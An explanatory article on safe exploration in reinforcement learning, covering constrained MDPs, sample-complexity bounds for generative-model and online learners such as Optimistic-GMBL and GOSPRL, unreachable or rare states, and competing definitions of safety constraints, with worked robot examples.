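# Safe exploration in reinforcement learning when states cannot be sampled at will

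## What does it mean to sample every state and action before planning?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe exploration means gathering the experience it needs without doing harm. Much of the mathematical theory of learning under safety limits avoids this problem by assuming that the learner can be placed in any situation at will, and can try every action there a fixed number of times before it makes a plan. A board of nine squares can illustrate this assumption and the problems it causes.

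### A grid with one bad square

*Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) tests two learning algorithms on a three-by-three board. A robot starts every run on the same square and has a fixed number of moves to reach a goal square, where it earns a reward of 1. Another square is bad, and each step spent there brings a penalty of 1. The paper is about physical systems under computer control, such as power grids, where the frequency must stay within tolerable limits, and radio networks, where safety rules cap the average radiated power. The bad square represents a breach of such a limit.

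The nine squares are the *states* of this problem and the four moves are its *actions*, which makes 36 *state-action pairs*. The moves are unreliable. For example, "right" might take the robot one square to the right with probability 0.8 and otherwise leave it where it is or drop it on some other square. The *transition model* is the full list of these probabilities, where P(s′|s,a) is the chance of landing in state s′ after action a in state s. The learner knows the rewards and costs but does not know the transition model at first. An *episode* is one run from the start square, and the *horizon* is its fixed length of H steps. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, which may depend on the time step.

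States, actions, rewards and a transition model together make up a Markov decision process, or MDP. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and on nothing earlier.) Adding costs, with a limit on each, turns it into a *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. With N kinds of cost, the problem is to choose the policy π that will

maximise V(π) = E[ Σₕ r(sₕ, aₕ) ]

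subject to Cᵢ(π) = E[ Σₕ cᵢ(sₕ, aₕ) ] ≤ C̄ᵢ for i = 1, …, N.

Here r is the reward, cᵢ is the i-th cost, C̄ᵢ is the limit on that cost, and E is the average over all the ways an episode can turn out. The sums run over the H steps. Because the limit applies to an average, single episodes may exceed it, and whether that counts as safe depends on the application. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues set the limit to zero on their board. Costs are never negative, so the robot meets this limit only if it never enters the bad square in any episode.

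In an ordinary MDP, some best policy always picks one definite action in each state at each step, and a computer can find it by working backwards from the last step. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) points out that both of these facts can fail in a CMDP. Suppose the robot can take a short route that reaches the goal with probability 0.9 but has an expected cost of 0.4, or a roundabout one that reaches it with probability 0.6 at no cost, and suppose the limit on expected cost is 0.1. Always taking the short route would exceed the limit. The best choice between them is to pick a route at random at the start, taking the short one with probability 0.25, which gives an expected cost of exactly 0.1 and a success rate of 0.675. Working backwards cannot find this answer, because the right action at one point depends on how much of the allowed cost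 the policy uses elsewhere.

Sample complexity and regret both measure how well a learner does. *Sample complexity* is the number of samples the learner needs before it can produce a nearly optimal policy. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues require that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy earns within ε of the best reward that any constraint-satisfying policy achieves and exceeds the limit on each expected cost by at most ε. *Regret* is the total reward the learner loses over all episodes compared with the best constraint-satisfying policy. Efroni and colleagues keep a similar total for constraint violations. Regret therefore depends on performance during learning, while sample complexity concerns only the final policy.

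### Optimistic-GMBL step by step

To "sample" a state-action pair is to take the action in the state once and record where it leads. A *generative model* is a simulator that does this on request for any pair. For the action "right" on the bad square, it returns a next square drawn from the true probabilities, without anyone having to bring the robot to the bad square first. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, trace the idea to 1999 work by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues used a generative model in their first algorithm, Optimistic-GMBL, short for "optimistic generative model based learning".

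The algorithm first samples each state-action pair n times and counts how often each next state occurs. If choosing "right" on some square led to the next square over in 790 of 1,000 samples, the estimated probability of that transition is 0.79. In general, the estimate P̂(s′|s,a) is the number of samples of (s,a) that landed in s′, divided by n. The table of all these estimates is the empirical model.

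Around each estimate the algorithm places an interval wide enough to contain the true probability almost certainly. The half-width of the interval is the smaller of two quantities:

√(L / 2n) and √(2·P̂·(1 − P̂)·L / n) + 2L / 3n, where L = log(4/δ′).

All logarithms are natural, and δ′ is the small share of the total failure probability δ that the algorithm assigns to each estimate. The first quantity comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound that depends only on the number of samples. The second comes from Bernstein's inequality and is tighter when the estimate is close to 0 or 1, as it is for rare slips. The *confidence set* contains every transition model whose entries fall inside these intervals.

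What remains is to compute a plan, and for CMDPs the standard tool is linear programming, the maximisation of a linear expression under linear constraints. The trick is to stop looking for the policy directly and to look for frequencies. Let μ(s,a,h) be the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a at step h. The expected reward is then the sum of μ(s,a,h)·r(s,a) over all states, actions and steps, and each expected cost is a sum of the same form. Both are linear in μ. The frequencies also have to fit together, since the robot can only be on a square at step h if some move at step h − 1 brought it there:

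Σ_a μ(s,a,h) = Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) · μ(s′,a′,h−1).

Once the program has found the best frequencies, the policy takes action a in state s at step h with probability μ(s,a,h) divided by the sum of μ(s,b,h) over all actions b. The same calculation gives the weighted coin in the two-route example.

This linear program needs a transition model P, and if we substitute the estimate P̂, it can have no solution even when an acceptable policy exists. Suppose slips make some contact with the bad square unavoidable, the limit on expected cost is 0.1, and the safest policy has a true expected cost of 0.099. If the samples happen to contain a few slips too many, the empirical model can put this policy's cost at 0.101 and every other policy's higher still, so no policy meets the limit. More samples make this less likely when the safest policy's true cost is below the limit, but if it is exactly at the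 limit, the estimate can exceed it however large n is. A limit of exactly zero avoids this problem because a slip that has zero probability never appears in the counts. An ordinary MDP also avoids it because without constraints every policy is allowed.

The repair is to let the program choose the transition model as well as the policy, from anywhere in the confidence set:

maximise V′(π) over all policies π and all models P′ in the confidence set, subject to Cᵢ′(π) ≤ C̄ᵢ for every i,

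where the primes mean that the averages use P′ in place of the true model. The true model lies in the confidence set with high probability, and HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues assume that under the true model some policy satisfies the constraints. That policy together with the true model is then one admissible answer, so the search cannot come back empty.

The product of P′ and μ is no longer linear, because both are unknown. The *extended linear program*, which Efroni and colleagues had introduced for CMDPs a few months earlier, avoids this problem by treating the product as a single unknown, q(s,a,s′,h), the probability that the robot is in s at step h, takes action a and lands in s′. The intervals around P̂ become linear limits on q. For each pair and step, the share of q that goes to s′ must stay within the interval's half-width of P̂(s′|s,a). This makes the program larger. On the nine-square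 board with ten steps, q has 3,240 entries, compared with 360 for μ.

### What optimism does here

*Optimism in the face of uncertainty* means planning with the most favourable model that the data still allow. Chen and colleagues credit the principle to Lai and Robbins, who in 1985 studied a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The gambler scores each machine by its average payout so far plus a bonus that shrinks the more that machine is played, then plays the machine with the highest score. Optimism leads the gambler to explore in this setting because machines with few plays have large bonuses. When the gambler tries one, either it turns out to be good or its score falls.

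Optimistic-GMBL uses optimism to make sure that a plan exists. It does not need optimism for exploration, because all the sampling is over before the planning starts. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues remark that a learner with a generative model and no constraints does not need optimism at all.

With enough samples, the plan is also a good one. The expected reward of any policy under the chosen model then differs from its true expected reward by at most a small error e, and the same holds for each cost. The optimistic plan's expected reward under that model is at least as high as the true expected reward of the best constraint-satisfying policy, because that policy and the true model were among the candidates. The plan's true expected reward is therefore at most e below that policy's. The plan's expected cost under the chosen model is within the limit, so its true expected cost exceeds the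 limit by at most e.

The program also uses favourable estimates of danger, so it may pick a policy because the data are consistent with slips into the bad square being a little rarer than they are. With ε = 0.2 and a limit of zero, the guarantee permits a final policy that spends a step on the bad square in one episode out of five.

Instead of using optimism, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, leave the empirical model unchanged and adjust the constraint limit before planning. For *relaxed feasibility*, where small violations are acceptable, they loosen the limit slightly. For *strict feasibility*, where the final policy must respect the true limit, they tighten it to leave a margin for estimation error. Optimistic-GMBL guarantees relaxed feasibility.

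### How many samples the guarantee takes

Optimistic-GMBL draws the following number of samples from every pair:

n = (256/ε²) · |S| · H³ · log( 12(N+2)|S||A|H / δ ),

where |S| is the number of states and |A| the number of actions. For the board, |S| = 9, |A| = 4 and N = 1. Take ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, and assume a horizon of H = 10. (The theorem holds only for ε below (2/9)·√(H/|S|), which is about 0.234 here, so 0.2 is allowed.) The factors are then:

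| Factor | Value on the board |
|---|---|
| H³/ε² | 25,000 |
| number of states | 9 |
| constant | 256 |
| logarithm | 11.8 |
| samples per pair | about 678 million |

The 36 state-action pairs require 24 billion samples in total, including 2.7 billion for the four pairs that belong to the bad square. Even a computer would need a long time to process that many samples, though the problem is tiny. A physical robot making one move per second would take 86 years to collect the samples from the bad square alone.

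Under this formula, doubling the horizon multiplies the sample count per pair by a little more than eight, and halving ε multiplies it by four. Adding constraints raises the count very little, because N appears only inside the logarithm. Going from one constraint to a hundred raises the count on the board by about 30 per cent. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues regard this as their main finding, since a power grid or a communication network can have many constraints.

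The 678 million samples are enough for every CMDP of this size, even in the worst case, but nobody has proved that so many are necessary. The number is this high partly because the constants in the proof are loose. With the same parameter values, the proof's final inequality already holds at about 442 million samples per pair.

A larger part comes from the factor |S| in the count per pair, which makes the total grow with the square of the number of states. In an ordinary MDP, the analysis can concentrate on the best policy, which the backward calculation identifies. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues had no such calculation for CMDPs, so they required the empirical model to be accurate for all policies at once, which adds the extra factor. Vaswani and colleagues later removed it. They subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and solve the resulting ordinary MDP. They then raise the multiple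 if the policy exceeds the cost limit, or lower it if the policy is below the limit, and repeat. The average of these policies is nearly optimal for the CMDP, and the sharper analysis applies in each round because the problem being solved is an ordinary MDP.

The result of Vaswani and colleagues is for problems without a fixed horizon, where each step counts γ times as much as the one before and 1/(1−γ) replaces H. Relaxed feasibility takes on the order of |S||A| / ((1−γ)³ε²) samples, which is the lowest possible order even without constraints. Strict feasibility multiplies this by 1/((1−γ)²ζ²), and they prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor. Here ζ is the *Slater constant*, the gap between the limit and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. On the board with a limit of zero, this gap is zero, so the bound for strict feasibility is not finite.

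Sampling every state-action pair remained in use after the 2020 bound. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (Buckley, Papathanasiou and Spanopoulos, 2025) extends the method of Vaswani and colleagues to several constraints, and its algorithm still begins by collecting the same number of samples from every pair. Better bounds reduce that number, but the algorithm still samples the bad square as often as any other. Meanwhile, learners that gather data by acting have caught up in the number of samples they need. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) gives a bound of order |S||A|H³/ε² for relaxed feasibility, which matches the known minimum for problems without constraints.

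### Why theorists assume it, and where it is true

A learner that has to act to collect data must both reach informative states and work out what to conclude from the data it finds there. A generative model removes the first problem. Chen and colleagues give this as a main reason for studying generative models, because it isolates the question of how much information a good plan requires. For a finite-horizon MDP without constraints, the answer is known up to logarithmic factors. If the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, the learner needs on the order of |S||A|H⁴/ε² samples in total, and no method can do better in the worst case.

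Results for generative models also serve as benchmarks for more realistic settings. A learner with a generative model can imitate an episode by requesting one step after another, so it can do anything that a learner limited to acting can do. A minimum number of samples proved for the generative model therefore applies to the acting learner too, but the reverse does not follow. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) ranks the generative model as the strongest kind of access. Next is the *local simulator*, which can restart only from states the learner has already visited, followed by ordinary online learning, in which every episode begins at the start.

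In some fields, the assumption that every state and action can be sampled is close to true. Liu, Yang and Vaswani (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model*, distinguish two cases. For an Atari video game, the simulator is the task itself. For a self-driving car, a simulator such as CARLA stands in for the road, so all the guarantees concern the simulated road. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues warn that a policy is only as good as the environment that produced it. Language model training is a newer case in which states are easy to sample. In *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025), the state is the prompt together with the text generated so far, and an action adds the next piece of text. The transitions are known exactly, and a programmer can restart from any half-finished sentence by pasting it in.

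A power grid cannot be restarted this way. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues raise two objections to their own Optimistic-GMBL when they introduce their second algorithm, Online-CRL, which collects samples by running episodes. One is that the learner may be unable to reach some states without following a suitable policy. A robot on a real board cannot start on the far side, so it has to cross the squares in between using moves whose effects it has yet to learn. A requirement of 678 million samples from a distant square does not specify how the robot should get there.

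The other objection is that some states may be unsafe, so a learner should not sample them often. Optimistic-GMBL samples the bad square exactly as often as every other square, and the definition of sample complexity does not penalize this. An algorithm can sample the bad square 2.7 billion times and still meet the definition if the policy it delivers avoids that square.

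## Why can some states not be sampled without a policy?

Outside a simulator, every sample costs a journey, and at first the learner does not know the way.

### Ten correct choices in a row

Suppose a robot can reach a room only through a corridor of ten squares. On each square, one of its two actions moves it forward and the other ends the episode, and which is which differs from square to square. To take a single sample in the room, the robot has to choose correctly ten times in a row.

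With ten squares, a robot that picks its actions at random succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or in 1 of 1,024 episodes, so it needs about a million episodes to collect 1,000 samples, while a robot that knows the way needs only 1,000. With twenty squares, the random robot would need about a billion episodes, and the other would still need 1,000. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, give this exponential growth as the reason simple random exploration fails.

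A learner can close almost all of the gap by recording which actions have worked. In each episode it repeats those actions and guesses only on the first square where it does not yet know the right one. A wrong guess makes the episode fail but shows that the other action is correct. At most ten episodes fail, so the learner has its 1,000 samples within 1,010 episodes. It can study the sixth square only because it has a policy that leads there.

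Real moves are less reliable. Suppose the right action moves the robot forward nine times in ten and otherwise ends the episode. Even the best policy then reaches the room with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. *Active Coverage for PAC Reinforcement Learning* (Al-Marjani, Tirinzoni and Kaufmann, 2023) explains that if p is the highest probability with which any policy reaches a state at a given step, one sample from there takes at least 1/p episodes on average. In the unreliable corridor, that is about 2.9 episodes. If p is one in a million, a sample takes at least a million episodes on average, even for a learner that knows the transition model exactly.

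### Distance and diameter

Some robots have no episodes. Nobody carries them back to the start, and they have to travel from wherever they happen to be. Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues (2020), in *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning*, study this case. They measure travel by the *shortest-path distance* from s to s′, the expected number of steps under the policy that gets there fastest:

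D(s→s′) = min over π of E[ steps from s to s′ under π ].

D_s′ is the distance to s′ from the farthest starting state, and the *diameter* D is the largest D_s′ over all states s′.

In a modified version of the corridor, a wrong choice sends the robot back to the first square, as does any action in the room. When moves are reliable, the diameter is 10, but a robot choosing at random takes 2,046 steps on average to get from the first square to the room. The diameter is therefore a poor guide to how long the trip takes a robot that doesn't already know the way.

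An MDP is *communicating* if, from every state, some policy leads to every other state. Under this definition, which *REGAL* (2012) also uses, the diameter is finite. Tarbouriech and colleagues assume that the MDP is communicating, since otherwise some quotas might never be met. The assumption also excludes irreversible mistakes. If a robot can fall down a staircase that it cannot climb, it cannot return to the states at the top, and the diameter is infinite.

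### GOSPRL step by step

Tarbouriech and colleagues divide the work between two algorithms. The first sets how many samples b(s,a) to collect from each state-action pair, as if it had a generative model. It could set the same quota for every pair, as Optimistic-GMBL does, or revise the quotas as data arrive. The second algorithm, GOSPRL (Goal-based Optimistic Sampling Procedure for Reinforcement Learning), collects those samples by acting. It repeats four steps until it has met every quota:

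1. List the states where at least one action is short of its quota. These under-sampled states become the goals.
2. Charge a cost of 1 for every step outside the goals, and compute the policy that reaches a goal at the lowest expected cost. The true transition model is unknown, so the calculation uses the most favourable model in the confidence set.
3. Follow this policy until the robot reaches a goal, or until the number of visits to some state-action pair has doubled since the attempt began.
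4. If the robot is at a goal, take an action that is still short of its quota there. Then update the estimates and return to the first step.

Without the second stopping condition, the robot could walk in circles forever, because the policy may rely on a transition that almost never happens. Once some count has doubled, the robot has enough new data to justify a new plan.

To find the optimistic policy, the algorithm computes the smallest number of steps v(s) that the data allow from each state:

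v(s) = min over a of { 1 + min over P′ of Σ_s′ P′(s′|s,a)·v(s′) }, with v = 0 at the goals.

The inner minimum is taken over the confidence set. Optimism drives exploration here, as it does for the gambler with the slot machines. The data don't rule out that an action the robot has never tried could lead straight to a goal, so the plan includes it.

GOSPRL always goes to the goal it can reach soonest according to its model, but this order is not always the best. Tarbouriech and colleagues compare finding the best order to a travelling-salesman problem. The computation needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of states, even when the transition model is known.

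### What the journeys cost

Let B be the total number of required samples. With high probability, GOSPRL collects them all within

Õ( B·D + D^(3/2)·|S|²·|A| )

steps, where Õ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. The first term pays for travel, at about D steps per sample. The second pays for learning the way and does not grow with B. In the corridor without episodes, there are 11 states, two actions and a diameter of 10. For 1,000 samples from the room, the travel term is 10,000 and the learning term is about 7,700.

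A finer version of the bound replaces B·D with the sum of D_s·b(s) over all states, where b(s) is the number of samples required in s, so states that are easy to reach count for less. Tarbouriech and colleagues also prove a lower bound of Ω(Σ_s D_s·b(s)), which means that in some MDPs every algorithm needs at least a constant multiple of this sum. Their example is a wheel in which each action at the hub moves the robot to one particular rim state with a small probability, say 0.01, and otherwise leaves it at the hub. Every rim state leads straight back to the hub. A sample from the rim therefore takes 101 steps on average. Trying to reach one rim state doesn't help with sampling the others, so the steps add up, even if the algorithm knows all the probabilities.

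Most environments are kinder than the wheel, because a robot passes through other states on its way. Tarbouriech and colleagues ran GOSPRL with the true transition model, which removes the cost of learning, and required ten samples from every state-action pair:

| Environment | Samples required | Σ D_s·b(s) | Steps taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiverSwim, a chain of 6 states | 120 | 959 | 250 |
| Corridor grid, 24 states | 960 | 13,695 | 3,157 |
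| Four-room grid, 43 states | 1,720 | 19,048 | 3,343 |

A sample cost two or three steps, about a quarter or less of what the sum predicts. Al-Marjani and colleagues give a measure for problems with episodes that takes shared journeys into account. A policy visits each pair at each step h with some probability ρ_h(s,a), and a quota of c_h(s,a) samples then takes about c_h(s,a)/ρ_h(s,a) episodes. The slowest quota determines the total, so the best achievable number of episodes is about

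φ*(c) = min over ρ of max over (h,s,a) of c_h(s,a) / ρ_h(s,a).

Collecting 1,000 samples of the correct action on each of the ten squares in the reliable corridor would take 10,000 episodes if each square needed separate trips. The formula gives 1,000, because every successful run samples all ten squares. Al-Marjani and colleagues prove that no algorithm can use substantially fewer episodes than φ*, even if it knows the transition model. Their algorithm, CovGame, comes close to this minimum, apart from a lower-order number of extra episodes for learning.

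In the main simulations, GOSPRL also had to learn the transition model. On the same three environments, it met all the quotas in every setting, and did so faster than the best alternative, a version of the standard optimistic learner UCRL that received a reward of 1 in under-sampled states. Uniformly random actions and a method that spreads visits as evenly as possible did poorly. GOSPRL also did better than the alternatives on randomly generated MDPs with random quotas of up to 100 samples, but with a quota of one sample per pair, the methods performed about equally well. Tarbouriech and colleagues shrank the confidence intervals to a tenth of their proper width to speed up learning, so the theorem does not strictly cover these runs.

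The division of labour can also require more steps. Tarbouriech and colleagues calculate that pairing GOSPRL with an existing algorithm for finding good policies with a generative model needs, in the worst case, up to D times as many steps as a learner designed from the outset for acting.

### States that no policy reaches

If no policy reaches a state, an algorithm that waits to fill a fixed quota of samples there never starts planning. Such states are common because programmers often define the states of a problem as all combinations of a few variables, some of which cannot occur. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric, 2018) counts 100 unreachable states among the 500 in Taxi, a standard test problem whose states combine the taxi's position, the passenger's position and the destination. In Mountain Car, where a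 car has to build up speed to climb a hill, the car cannot be at the left edge and already moving right, because it would have had to gain that speed beyond the edge.

Optimism makes this problem worse when there is no horizon. UCRL assigns a state it has never seen the highest possible reward and the highest probability of reaching it that the data allow. That probability shrinks with every failed attempt but never becomes zero, so UCRL keeps trying. In the Taxi simulations of Fruit and colleagues, UCRL's regret grew in proportion to time. When the 100 unreachable states were removed, it learned normally.

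A learner cannot simply exclude unreachable states, because it cannot tell them from states that are very hard to reach. Suppose an action leads to a valuable state with unknown probability q, and 1,000 attempts have all failed. The value q = 0.003 is still plausible, since it would produce 1,000 failures about one time in twenty. Fruit and colleagues prove that, because of this ambiguity, no algorithm can learn reasonably fast for every positive q and also keep its regret down to logarithmic growth when q is zero. Their algorithm, TUCRL, stops planning for unseen states from state-action pairs that it has already tried often, but reconsiders them from time to time. In their simulations, regret jumps when it does so, and the jumps come further and further apart.

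A fixed horizon removes this problem, as Fruit and colleagues note, because a learner explores only what it can reach in H steps. It does not help when a quota is impossible to meet. For problems without a horizon, Tarbouriech and colleagues offer a variant of GOSPRL in which the user sets a limit L on how far away a state may be. If collecting the samples takes longer than it should with a diameter of L, the algorithm stops and reports that every state still short of its quota is too far away. L replaces the diameter D in the bound. The user has to choose L without knowing the distances, and a value that is too small leaves out states that might matter.

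### States rare enough to ignore

Jin and colleagues derive such a cut-off from the accuracy that the final policy needs. Their subject is *reward-free exploration*, in which the learner first gathers data without any reward and must afterwards be able to plan for every reward function that someone might give it. They call a state s at step h *δ-significant* if some policy reaches it with probability at least δ:

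max over π of P(sₕ = s under π) ≥ δ.

The learner can ignore all other states because errors about them change a policy's estimated value only slightly. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so whatever happens after an insignificant state changes the total by at most H. The robot is in a particular insignificant state at step h with probability below δ, and there are at most |S| such states. Errors about them therefore change the estimated value by at most H·|S|·δ at each step and H²·|S|·δ over the whole episode. Jin and colleagues set δ = ε/(2|S|H²), which keeps this error below ε/2. On the three-by-three board with H = 10 and ε = 0.2, δ is 1/9,000, so the learner can ignore a square at a given step if no policy reaches it at that step in more than one in 9,000 episodes.

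For the remaining states, the exploration procedure takes each state and step in turn, sets a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 everywhere else, and runs EULER, an existing learning algorithm, on this artificial task. The best policy for the task is the one most likely to reach the target. The procedure keeps every policy that EULER tried and changes it to choose uniformly among the actions on reaching the target. After doing this for every target, it runs N more episodes, each with a policy drawn at random from the whole collection. These episodes visit each significant state and take each action there with probability at least 1/(2|S||A|H) times the highest that any policy could achieve. A planner can then estimate the transition model from the counts and use it for any reward.

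The number of episodes is at most of the order

H⁵·|S|²·|A| / ε² + H⁷·|S|⁴·|A| / ε,

up to logarithmic factors. Jin and colleagues prove that at least the order of H²|S|²|A|/ε² is necessary, so the first term has the right dependence on everything except the horizon. The price of not knowing the reward is a factor of |S|, since a single known reward takes on the order of H²|S||A|/ε². The second term is minor when ε is very small, but it dominates on the board. Without constants and logarithms, the first term is 810 million and the second is 1.3 trillion. The second becomes the smaller one only when ε falls below about 0.0001.

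Al-Marjani and colleagues apply the same idea to the quotas by making each one proportional to the highest probability of reaching the pair. A pair that the best policy reaches in one episode out of 100 then needs a hundredth as many samples as a pair reached in every episode, so its quota takes no more episodes to fill. Researchers still leave out states that are hard to reach. *From Generative to Episodic* (2025), which studies learning algorithms that give the same result when rerun on fresh data, collects samples only from states it classifies as "non-ignorable".

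### A rare state that is catastrophic

The case for ignoring rare states depends on rewards lying between 0 and 1. Suppose that one square on the board destroys the robot at the last step, that no policy reaches it at that step in more than one episode out of 100,000, and that the loss is equivalent to a million units of reward. With δ = 1/9,000, the procedure can ignore this square. But a policy that reaches it once in 100,000 episodes loses an average of 10 units per episode, as much as the maximum reward from ten steps. Another policy might never go near the square, and there may be too little data to distinguish the two.

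The theorem still holds if we divide all rewards and losses by a million, but then both ε and δ have to shrink by the same factor to keep the same accuracy. The number of episodes that EULER needs for each target grows in proportion to 1/δ, so it rises by a factor of at least a million. Also, the procedure learns about the square by visiting it. It sets a reward of 1 for reaching each state in turn, including this one, so it trains policies to destroy the robot as often as possible.

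The average may also be the wrong objective. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Wang and Huang, 2022) considers an unmanned helicopter whose controls occasionally fail, and which must still not crash onto the workers below. The learner maximises *iterated conditional value-at-risk*, which at every step averages over only the worst share α of what could happen next. With α = 0.05, a failure that has probability 0.01 makes up a fifth of the worst 5 per cent, so it counts as if its probability were 0.2. A crash that takes three such failures in a row has a true probability of one in a million, but it counts as 0.2³, or 0.008. Jin and colleagues rely on a state's importance being proportional to how often the robot visits it, and this no longer holds under the new objective.

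This changes how much exploration is necessary. The regret bound of Du and colleagues contains the factor

min{ 1/√w, 1/√(α^(H−1)) },

where w is the smallest non-zero probability with which any policy visits any state at any step. For a very cautious learner the first part is the smaller one, and with w at one in a million it multiplies the bound by 1,000. A factor of this kind also appears in their lower bound, so a better algorithm could not remove it. A learner that cares about rare disasters has to explore the states that lead to them, however hard they are to reach.

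None of these methods limits the harm that the learner does while it explores. In GOSPRL every under-sampled state is a goal, including dangerous ones. Tarbouriech and colleagues tested a partial remedy on a grid where the shortest path from the start to the only state with a quota runs through a trap. Ordinary GOSPRL took 253 steps on average to collect its samples and entered the trap 44.6 times. When they raised the cost of each step in the trap from 1 to 10, the visits fell to 4.7 and the number of steps rose to 520. They had to tell the algorithm beforehand where the trap was. The higher cost would not have kept the robot out if the trap had had its own quota, because the robot would have had to enter the trap to meet it.

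## What makes a state unsafe to visit?

Raising the cost of each step in a trap makes visits rarer but does not rule them out. Whether rare visits count as safe depends on the definition of safety, and researchers use several. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven just among those that limit a numerical cost.

An example shows how the definitions differ. In every episode, a robot carries a parcel across a plateau, either along a cliff edge or inland. The edge route is shorter and earns more reward, but the robot falls in 2 per cent of the episodes when it takes this route. The inland route has no risk of a fall. Each fall has a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 0.01.

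### Limits on an average

The expected-cost constraint that defines a CMDP allows the robot to take the edge route in half of its episodes, chosen at random. Its expected cost is then exactly 0.01, so it falls an average of ten times in 1,000 episodes without violating the constraint.

HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues warn that their method sets no limit on what happens in a single run, so a system could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states. In a power grid, this could be enough to trip the breakers, which respond to the current at that moment rather than its average over many runs.

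Averaging over episodes also assumes that each one starts with a working robot. In *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026) describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses one point per step. The direct route takes ten steps through a crowd, with a 1 per cent chance on each trip that someone destroys the robot. The safe route takes 20 steps. The direct route earns about 89 points per trip on average and the safe one 80. But a robot that always takes the direct route completes only 99 deliveries on average before it is destroyed, for a total of 8,910 points. A robot on the safe route passes that total after 112 trips and keeps earning. The direct route is better only if destroyed robots are replaced for free.

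It also matters whether the limit applies to the number of harmful steps or to the chance of any harm. If the fallen robot lies at the foot of the cliff for five steps, and each counts as harmful, the expected number of harmful steps on the edge route is 0.1, although the chance of a fall is still 0.02. The expected number of harmful steps is never smaller than the chance of at least one. As Wachi and colleagues explain, researchers therefore often limit the expected number, which is easier to optimise, and accept that this is stricter than necessary.

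### Violations added up over episodes

A learner that does not yet know the transition model may exceed the limit in some episodes. There are two ways to add up these violations over K episodes. If πₖ is the policy in episode k, C(πₖ) its expected cost and C̄ the limit, they are

weak violation = Σₖ ( C(πₖ) − C̄ ),

strong violation = Σₖ max{ 0, C(πₖ) − C̄ }.

In the weak sum, an episode below the limit cancels one above it. Suppose the robot takes the edge route in odd-numbered episodes and the inland route in even-numbered ones, so its expected cost alternates between 0.01 above the limit and 0.01 below it. After 1,000 episodes, the weak violation is zero and the strong violation is 5. If the robot instead tossed a coin at the start of each episode to choose its route, both sums would be zero.

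The strong sum limits how unevenly the learner spreads the risk, but it does not mean fewer falls here, because the robot falls ten times on average in either case. If the robot carried passengers, those in odd-numbered episodes would face twice the permitted risk, and they would not benefit from the next passenger facing none. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) make a similar point in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* about a vehicle that hits a wall in one episode and drives too cautiously in the next.

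Efroni and colleagues introduced both sums for CMDPs and found that the guarantee depends on how the learner plans. Their algorithms based on linear programming keep the strong violation to the order of √K. They could bound only the weak violation for their faster algorithms, which adjust a penalty on the cost after each episode, much as the method of Vaswani and colleagues does between rounds. Under these faster algorithms, the individual policies can keep switching between the edge route and the inland one, even though their average approaches the best policy. According to *A Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained MDPs with Uniform PAC Guarantees* (2024), researchers often report only the weak sums.

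Müller and colleagues reduce the oscillations by rewarding the policy for staying somewhat random and penalising large Lagrange multipliers. In simulations of a small random problem where reward and safety conflicted, the unmodified algorithm kept violating the constraint throughout, while the new one settled down. The unmodified algorithm did better on the weak sums. They tuned the new algorithm by hand for these runs, because with the settings from their theorem the benefit takes many episodes to appear. The theorem bounds the strong violation by the order of K^0.93. Ignoring constants, this is about 380,000 for a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) later achieved the √K rate.

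A bound on the strong violation also limits the number of bad episodes. If the violations sum to 5, at most 500 episodes can exceed the limit by 0.01 or more. The bound does not guarantee that every episode is safe. Müller and colleagues note that no learner can explore an unknown CMDP without violations unless it has further information. Among the online algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for limits on expected total cost, only DOPE guarantees safety during training.

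### A limit at every step

A *hard constraint* applies to every step of every episode. In *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023) call an action unsafe in a state if it has any chance of causing a violation. A state is unsafe if every action there is unsafe. Under this rule the robot may never take the edge route, even if it fell only once in a million episodes.

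A limit on the total cost of an episode can also be a hard constraint. Suppose the robot can survive three bumps per episode but not a fourth. Wachi and colleagues show that such a limit is equivalent to a limit at every step if the learner tracks the remaining allowance and never takes an action whose cost could exceed it.

An action can be harmless now but leave only harmful actions later, so checking each step by itself is not enough. Suppose a strip of loose gravel separates the ledge from the drop. Stepping onto the gravel does no harm, but from there the robot slides over the edge whatever it does. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter call this "delayed danger" in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2021). Their example is a tightrope walker who has lost balance but has not yet fallen.

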